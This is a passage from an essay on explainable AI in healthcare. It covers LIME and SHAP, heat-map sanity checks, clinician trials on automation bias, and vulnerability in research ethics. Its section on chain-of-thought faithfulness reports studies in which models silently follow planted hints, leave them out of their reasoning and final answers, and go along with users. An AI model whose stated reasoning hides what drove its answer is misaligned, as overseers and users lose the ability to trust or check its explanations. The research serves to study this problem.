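For B, the surrogate is only five points off, but the reason it gives is completely wrong. LIME would normally fit a new surrogate for B, which would correct most of the error. But someone still has to decide how widely to spread the copies. If the software spreads them evenly around a patient who scores 6 on both features, the surrogate gives each feature half the credit, even though in almost every copy only one feature determines the risk.

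SHAP, the method that the krisenchat researchers used, would give a different answer even for patient A. It averages what each feature adds over every order in which the features could enter. If the starting point is zero on both scores, breathlessness adds 60 points when it enters first and 10 when it enters after confusion, for an average of 35. Confusion adds 50 points when it enters first and none when it enters second, so SHAP gives it 25 of the 60 points, whereas the surrogate gave it none.

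Both calculations are correct. LIME estimated the effect of small changes to A's record, while SHAP divided up the difference between A and a patient with no symptoms. But a doctor who sees only a bar chart labelled "reasons" could easily confuse the two. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge more generally that different techniques may give inconsistent results and that there is no objective standard for checking them.

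### The case against relying on them

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden‐Rayner and Beam argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to reach the same goals, and caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

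Their objection, as Cinà and colleagues report it, is narrower than the title suggests. They think explanations can help describe a model's general behaviour but not judge a single case, because users often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense for that case and fall back on intuition. In a 2020 talk covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases. So a heat map might help an engineer find faults in a model, even though a doctor should not rely on it when treating a patient.

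A heat map shows which part of an image a model used, but not how the model used it. If the map highlights the area around a kidney, a doctor will naturally assume that the model recognised the kidney. Cinà and colleagues, who defend explainable AI, concede that nobody can tell this from the map, since the model may have responded to something else in the same place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, so they don't explain why the network would choose one label over the other.

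Cinà and colleagues reply that this matters less for health records, where each entry has a clear meaning. If a method highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether glucose is a plausible reason for the prediction. Text seems to fall somewhere in between. The word "pills" has a meaning of its own, but a user who writes it may be describing a prescription or a plan to overdose, and highlighting the word doesn't show which one the model responded to.

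Babic and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation need not have any causal connection with the prediction, so it may leave doctors with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model. They also want explanations to be robust, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations, but changing a few pixels can produce a very different one. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review, describes this problem in recordings of the heart's electrical activity, where background noise or a small movement of an electrode can drastically shift the heat map without changing the diagnosis.

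Like London, Babic and colleagues want regulators to focus on how a device performs when its intended users operate it, including through clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. But for decisions about who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine, they favour an inherently interpretable model even if it is less accurate, because they think patients are owed a fair procedure that they can inspect in advance.

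Rudin would go much further in replacing black boxes. She argues that an explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would simply be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users may not know which ones. Taken alone, this argument proves less than Rudin suggests, because people can rely on a simplification, such as a street map, if they know roughly what it leaves out.

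Rudin's stronger argument is that an explanation can match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a program that used only those two could produce similar scores. The simple model's fit was therefore weak evidence about what COMPAS computes.

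Rudin adds that an interpretable model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin has proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. A chatbot developer could pass this test fairly easily, since no interpretable model does what a chatbot does. The proposal might have more effect on a separate component that decides when to show a user a crisis line number, because an interpretable model could be about as accurate at that task.

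### Testing the heat maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested in two ways whether heat maps depend on what a model has learned. They first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that describes the trained network should change drastically. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting maps with those from properly trained networks.

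Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which finds the outlines in a picture without using a model, produced very similar images. The two failed methods seem to have traced the shapes in the photograph, which would look convincing to anyone who expected the network to attend to those shapes.

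Some other methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients produces a map by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Adebayo and colleagues could still see the outline of a bird in these maps after randomising several blocks of layers. But the ranking of pixels, from those that counted for the label to those that counted against it, lost nearly all resemblance to the original as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that someone judging by eye would have missed.

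*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the test depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. A map that stays the same when the weights are random is no guide to that network, but passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

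Other researchers have compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' markings on chest X-rays showing ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined them independently to show how well people do. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the standard was about a quarter lower on average than the three radiologists', and it did worst on small or irregular findings. The networks detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices with an area under the curve of about 0.97, but the hottest point on the map fell on the device only about a third of the time.

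This is a good reason not to use such maps to locate disease, but it is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful. The radiologists marked where the device was, and the network may have recognised these patients by something else in the picture. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, criticises heat maps for highlighting surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts, but if a model relies on staples, a map that highlights them is accurate and probably the most useful map its developer could get.

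### When a model explains itself

A chatbot can also explain its advice in ordinary language, but it generates the explanation like any other reply, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation that produced the advice.

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than a rationale written afterwards because the model takes it as input, so it can influence the answer. But the activations also carry information that never appears in the text, and it can leave out something that changed the answer.

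In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular option. The hints included an expert's opinion and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so the detail in an explanation does not show that it is complete.

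Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

The kind of hint made a large difference. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, an expert's opinion 53.9%, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5%. The last two hints are more like what people in distress tell chatbots, such as what they believe or what the chatbot said last week. Exam questions are very different from such conversations, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a chatbot's reasoning would reveal when it was merely going along with the user.

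These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which accepted key phrases such as "the professor said" and sent only unclear cases to other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For hints that gave an expert's opinion, it gave 97.3%, against 53.9% from the stricter judge. The tested models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge did not always count a mention as admitting influence.

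Users may not see the reasoning. In a rough keyword check, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. That may be too strong, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the answer misses the information.

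Anthropic has said in its reports on new models that recent versions rarely use such hints, leaving it without a reliable measure of faithful reasoning. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from the safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. Every Claude model it tested still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. All thirty models in the study, from several companies, were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often but rarely mentioned them, although the researchers could read only a summary of the reasoning for these and many other recent models.

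The replication also failed to reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1. R1's reasoning appeared far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported when a recent Claude model was the judge, but the rate came close to theirs when an older Claude model judged the same transcripts. Young also measured a higher rate for R1, 74.8% compared with the original 39%. Rates such as 25% or 39% are therefore not fixed properties of a model, but even at 74.8%, R1 did not acknowledge about a quarter of the switches.

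Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. For example, a model may answer yes when asked whether one thing is bigger than another, answer yes again when asked the reverse, and give a sensible-looking argument each time. A bias towards yes seems to explain both answers, but it appears in neither argument. Reasoning models in the study were generally more faithful than others but still had this problem.

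*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to how these experiments define faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for a mention can mislead because a model may mention a hint that didn't influence it. The objection is reasonable, since an explanation can be incomplete without being false. But for a release decision, an omission can be just as harmful as a false explanation if the missing factor is the one that endangers users.

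A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it omits some causes of the reply. If a chatbot's reasoning contains a plan to keep a lonely user talking past midnight, its developer has learned something important. Reasoning that contains nothing alarming is much weaker evidence that the reply is safe.

### What approximations are good for

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, *Hastings Center Report*, 2025) accept that these explanations only approximate a black-box model, but argue that they are still useful. Scientists learn a good deal from idealised models that are literally false. Similarly, a doctor who has seen some explanations may get better at predicting how a program's output will change when a patient's details change. Hatherley et al. call this functional understanding and cite an experiment in which explanations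 improved such predictions.

In the example of the two patients, someone who learned from A's explanation that breathlessness raises the risk would have functional understanding of patients like A but would make mistakes about B. The explanation would not show them where it stops applying. A developer could reduce this danger by testing the explanation on nearby cases and reporting where it fails, which is feasible with two features but much harder with a whole conversation.

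Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system found lung lesions more accurately when they had heat maps as well as its predictions. Accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points, and this seems to be because the radiologists followed the system more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. This is direct evidence that an imperfect explanation can help. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments found no benefit or even harm, so a good result with one group of doctors may not carry over to another.

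They also argue that a post-hoc explanation can help a doctor justify a decision when it comes with other information, such as how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and where it is known to fail. That seems right, but most of the justification would then come from the other information, which a developer can provide without explaining individual outputs.

Critics may also be holding machines to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and patients rely on them anyway. But patients have other grounds for trusting experts, including their training and record, which are closer to validation than to explanation. Hatherley and colleagues reject the idea of a "silver bullet" and, in addition to post-hoc explanations, want better training for doctors and continued checks after release.

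Most of these benefits depend on the reader being able to check the explanation against independent knowledge, as a radiologist can by looking at the X-ray. A person in crisis who asks a chatbot to justify its advice usually cannot do this. The chatbot's engineers, however, can treat the explanation as a guess about the model and test it.

### Changing the model's internals

Looking inside a model may still be useful despite the failures of post-hoc explanation. Gradients and LIME estimate how the output responds to changes in the input, and many different internal mechanisms could produce the same response. Some interpretability methods instead change an activation while the model is running and measure the effect on the output.

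Researchers could test their explanation of the krisenchat model by suppressing a direction in its activations that they think represents hopelessness. If they are right, scores should fall for messages that express hopelessness and change little for messages that are worrying for other reasons. If nothing happens, or all scores fall equally, they have good reason to doubt their explanation. The maps from guided backpropagation offered no such check, because they looked equally plausible whether or not the network had learned anything.

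Rudin argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to a model without being the model. This argument has little force when researchers claim only that one internal quantity affects one output under stated conditions. Such a claim isn't a simplified copy of the whole model, and it can be true even if the researchers know nothing else about the network.

Interventions can still mislead. Suppressing a direction may push the activations to values that never occur in normal use, so that the score falls because the model is malfunctioning. Researchers would need to suppress random directions of the same size to see whether any disturbance would have lowered the score. The direction they label hopelessness may also represent negative mood in general, so they would need to try the intervention on messages that are sad but not hopeless. Another part of the network may compensate for the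 change and make an important direction look irrelevant.

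## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Engineers can test an explanation by intervening on the model, but medical software mostly shows its explanations to doctors. The hope is that a doctor who sees why a program made a prediction will notice when the reason is bad. If that worked, a company could release a model it did not understand and rely on users to catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians advice, some of it deliberately wrong, with and without explanations.

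### Better on average, or better at catching errors?

An explanation can raise doctors' average accuracy without making them better at rejecting an AI model's wrong advice. To separate the two effects, researchers need to know what each doctor would have decided alone. The informative cases are those in which only the doctor or only the model is right.

| Doctor's own answer | Program's advice | What the doctor does | Name |
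|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Follows the advice | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Follows the advice | Over-reliance |

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, is a common cause of over-reliance. Psychologists first described it in aviation. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, an error the table leaves out.

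Let $A$ be the share of cases in which the doctor alone is wrong and the program is right, and $B$ the share in which the doctor is right and the program is wrong. If doctors adopt right advice at rate $p$ and hold on to their own right answers at rate $q$, their accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = A\,p - B\,(1 - q),$$

assuming that they change nothing when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose $A$ is 20% and $B$ is 5%. With $p$ at 50% and $q$ at 90%, accuracy rises by 9.5 points. If persuasive explanations push $p$ up to 80% and $q$ down to 40%, it rises by 13 points. The average has improved, yet doctors now abandon right answers six times as often. A study that reported only the average would count these explanations as a success.

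### How readily doctors follow wrong advice

Estimates of automation bias vary a great deal with the task. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimates. Wrong advice led them to replace a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7% of the time, which is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

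A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much bigger effects. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong (45.5%, compared with 82.3% when it was correct). These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones.

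Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in summer 2025, in a trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

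Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), and for the top diagnosis alone it was 18.3 points. Participants could ignore the advice, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Training and free choice therefore did not prevent the harm, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether training reduced it. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so part of the gap is again the benefit of good advice. Because it varied only whether the advice was right, it can't show whether the accompanying reasons made the advice more convincing.

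Doctors can also benefit too little from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 US physicians to use either GPT-4 alongside their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (−4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A useful explanation would have to make doctors more willing to follow good advice and less willing to follow bad advice.

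### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues tested this directly in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. A patient could have more than one of these.

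MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map of the chest X-ray with each prediction, and 231 to see the prediction alone.

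One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted the irrelevant information the model was using, such as low bone density in these older patients. The researchers meant the problem to be obvious and expected clinicians who saw such a map to distrust the prediction.

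Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (68.3% to 77.8%). The predictions changed their accuracy as follows.

| Model | Explanation | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Ordinary | Heat map | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The ordinary model helped a little. Adding heat maps may have helped slightly more, but the two intervals overlap so much that the extra 1.5 points could easily be chance. The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary one did good, and adding heat maps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points. The confidence interval for that reduction runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage, but they are very unlikely to have undone all of it.

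More faithful maps would probably not have fixed this. The maps already highlighted something the model was using, but a doctor who saw the highlighted bones still had to work out, from one patient at a time, that the model was treating signs of age as signs of pneumonia. An engineer who compared the maps of several hundred patients over 80 would be much more likely to notice the pattern. The trial is therefore weak evidence against using explanations to audit a model before release, which is the use Ghassemi recommended.

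The study has other limits. Clinicians answered an online survey with no patient at risk, they were younger than average, and six cases gave them little chance to learn what a normal heat map looks like. The researchers chose severe biases, so the 11-point loss is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary hospital software. They also tested only heat maps, so the study doesn't show whether a sentence such as "this prediction is based mainly on the patient's age" would have worked better.

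### Hiding the prediction instead

If doctors can't tell which predictions to ignore, the software could withhold the doubtful ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the same kind of patient. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the researchers replaced all the wrong predictions, and a few right ones to make the filter realistic, with the message "the model defers to you".

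The main results cover only the conditions that the filter picked out, nearly all of which the model had got wrong. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong predictions, and 55% when the software hid them. The difference between 55% and 62% is not statistically significant, but the kinds of error changed. Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal rate of about 40%. However, clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment when the predictions were hidden, compared with 31% without AI and 41% when they saw the wrong predictions.

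The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Many may still have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the model's predictions for other conditions. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. But the filter in this study had access to the correct answers, which no real filter has, and clinicians still didn't decide the way they did without AI.

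### Reasons for choosing an antidepressant

Mental health is closer to what people discuss with chatbots, and experts in it often disagree. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each made five choices alone and twelve with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. One in three recommendations was wrong, such as venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

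Some recommendations came with no explanation, and others came with a placebo explanation, with only the information that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. A third version listed four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation, and a fourth gave relevant rules of thumb, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0) choice.

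Clinicians averaged 0.357 alone, 0.384 with right recommendations and 0.299 with wrong ones. Only the drop with wrong recommendations was statistically significant. Clinicians did worst, averaging 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a list of features, and this was the only kind of explanation that produced a significant drop by itself compared with working alone. They averaged 0.298 when a wrong recommendation had no explanation, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely. The experiment therefore shows that listing features did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but it does not show that the list made wrong advice more harmful. Rules of thumb had the highest average of the four, at 0.327, though that difference may also be due to chance.

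The clinicians were about as confident in their choices after wrong recommendations as after right ones. Those who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning followed the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar with it. But clinicians who knew more about the technology chose less accurately overall. Since two-thirds of the recommendations were right, someone who ignored nearly all of them would reject more good advice than bad.

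### Written reasons and citations

Chatbots give explanations in sentences and may cite sources. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice for each block of 20 came with no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation or both.

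Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants with only a written explanation also agreed with the advice more often overall. This helped them when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, which is partly why average accuracy did not differ significantly. On average, participants ranked the model with written explanations highest of the four. They thought the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, though the underlying model was the same.

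Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct, which is different from whether it accurately described the model's reasoning. Correct explanations improved participants' decisions when the model's advice was right but worsened them when it was wrong. In one case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations misled participants into agreeing. When the diagnosis was wrong, a poor explanation was more helpful because it revealed the error. Improving a model's explanations could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

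Citations seem safer because a reader can check them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease. It searches guidelines and a textbook before answering, and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

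The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven of them improved and only one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Wrong advice from CORA accounted for 17 of those 23. That is only 2.3% of all decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which a physician was right and CORA was wrong. The overall rate of over-reliance can be low just because the system was rarely wrong.

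What physicians did in a disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

The cells in the bottom row are small. The confidence intervals are 79.2% to 100% and 17.2% to 52.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain. Chanda and colleagues also did not randomise how supportive the citations were. Physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly persuaded by the answer may have been more inclined to rate its citations as supportive. Hard questions could produce the same pattern, because an unsure physician may both find a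 weak citation convincing and abandon a correct answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show how much of the benefit or harm the citations caused.

Trusting answers that seemed well supported was a good policy for the physicians on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in at least one citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. The policy failed when a cited passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer, which left the physicians without their best sign that the answer might be wrong.

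### When explanations did help people catch errors

Some of the evidence is positive. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Thirty-eight of the 53 reported that these features made a system easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. Twenty-two, including some of the same studies, found that the format mattered and that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance.

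Many of the favourable results don't show how explanations affect decisions when the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made participants agree with it more often would have improved their scores. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the improvement from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

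A few studies do separate right advice from wrong. Strong and colleagues describe one in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, but a combined score can hide which of the two improved. The study of lung lesions that Hatherley and colleagues cite is better evidence, since those radiologists seem to have overruled the system more often when it was wrong. Kayser and colleagues found that participants shown both a heat map and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than participants shown no explanation when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice. A developer can't count on that match, because ensuring it would require knowing which advice was wrong.

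Outside medicine, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (2024) reports experiments on choosing job candidates. Heat maps made people rely more on correct advice without increasing their reliance on wrong advice. This is better than the pattern with CORA's citations, but the heat maps still gave no protection against errors.

One plausible account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it is much easier than solving the problem from scratch. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this with mazes. People over-relied less on an AI's solution when the explanation was a highlight in the maze than when it was a written description, which took more effort to follow. The account fits the radiologists, who could look at the marked spot and see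 whether it contained a lesion. It also fits the failure of the heat maps over bone, because knowing that the model had used that area did not tell a doctor whether the patient had pneumonia.

### What carries over to chatbots

None of these experiments involved patients using a chatbot, so their lessons for chatbots are inferences. The participants in the studies by Kayser et al. and Chanda et al. were also medically trained and knew they were taking part in a test. But the worrying results concern confident prose and links to sources, the forms of explanation that chatbots use most.

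Patients are usually less equipped than physicians to judge AI advice. The physicians who used CORA wrote down an answer before they saw its advice, so many who rejected a wrong answer had a right one to return to. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe to stop taking an antidepressant suddenly probably doesn't know the answer. If the reply is wrong but gives a sensible-sounding reason, they may have nothing to compare it with and, unlike a hospital patient, no clinician to review it first. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that even clinicians don't always review AI output effectively or consistently.

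Patients know some things that their doctors don't, such as which drugs they have taken, what happened last time and how they feel today, so they could catch a reply that rests on a mistake about any of these. This suggests that a chatbot should state the facts about the user that its advice depends on, in a form the user can check at a glance. For example, it might say it is assuming that the user has taken the drug for less than a month and has no other prescriptions. Stating these facts would help less with errors about pharmacology, which the user could catch only by reading and understanding a source.

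The study of hidden predictions also suggests that a chatbot that declines to comment on one of several symptoms may leave the user thinking that symptom is harmless, even if the company intended only to be cautious. Stating plainly that the symptom still needs attention, and from whom, might reduce the problem. It may not be enough, though, because the clinicians in that study had confirmed that they understood what a deferral meant.

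Other features of these experiments don't carry over well to chatbot conversations. Each participant made a series of separate decisions, each with a correct answer that experts had agreed on in advance. A conversation with a chatbot may go on for weeks, and questions such as whether to confront a parent or go back to work often have no single right answer. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that even for clinicians, measures such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's task often fail to capture when a tool is useful.

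For these reasons, a company can't treat a chatbot's explanations as a safeguard just because users like them or average accuracy goes up. It would have to give some wrong advice to people similar to its users, in a setting where they couldn't act on it, and compare how often they reject it with and without the explanation.

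## What changes when the user is vulnerable

To run such a test on people similar to its users, a company needs some idea of which users are vulnerable. Research ethics has two accounts of vulnerability, because the committees that approve medical studies have long had to decide which participants need extra protection.

### Groups and layers

The older account of vulnerability lists vulnerable groups. Palk, Bitta and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, describe how research guidelines have traditionally treated groups such as psychiatric inpatients as vulnerable. Lange, Rogers and Dodds, in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, complain that founding documents of bioethics often list such groups without analysing what makes them vulnerable. But a list is easy to apply, since a committee can check whether someone is under 18 or in hospital.

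The bioethicist Florencia Luna thinks these labels stereotype people, and proposes treating vulnerability as layers that come and go with circumstances. In *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an episode of the podcast *Just Emergencies*, Luna explains that a woman acquires a layer of vulnerability if she has an unwanted pregnancy in a country that does not let her end it, but is not vulnerable just because she is a woman. A layer harms someone only when a "stimulus condition" triggers it, and some layers cascade, creating new layers or making existing ones worse. Palk and colleagues give the example of a student with an undiagnosed psychiatric disorder who cannot concentrate, has to leave university, and then becomes more ill and isolated. Luna wants policymakers to rank layers by how harmful and how probable they are, remove or reduce the worst, and help people protect themselves.

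The two accounts disagree about a fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot to check her algebra. The group account counts her as vulnerable for the whole session. On Luna's account, she has layers of vulnerability, such as inexperience and dependence on her parents, but nothing in an algebra problem triggers them. If she then writes that she hasn't eaten since yesterday and wants help to keep going, the same layers matter a great deal.

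An adult in a first manic episode has no diagnosis and may feel better than ever, so he would not be on a list of vulnerable users. He is sleeping very little and is unusually sure of himself, and a reply that praises his plan to put his savings into a business could trigger serious harm. The harm could get worse if the debts lead to a quarrel with his wife and he spends even more time with the chatbot. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases linked to chatbots at one large medical center involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A list of people with a known psychotic disorder would have missed most of these patients when their symptoms began. The figure does not prove that first-episode patients run a higher risk, which would depend on how many of the center's psychosis patients were in a first episode and how often doctors asked about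 chatbots.

Someone who has lost a brother may be much more vulnerable at two in the morning, alone and unable to sleep, than at breakfast with family. Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco published the case of a woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, as The Dallas Express reports. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, she was 26 and had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but no history of psychosis. She developed psychosis even though she was a medical professional who understood how the technology worked. A single case can't establish that the chatbot caused the psychosis, especially as she took prescription stimulants, which can contribute to it.

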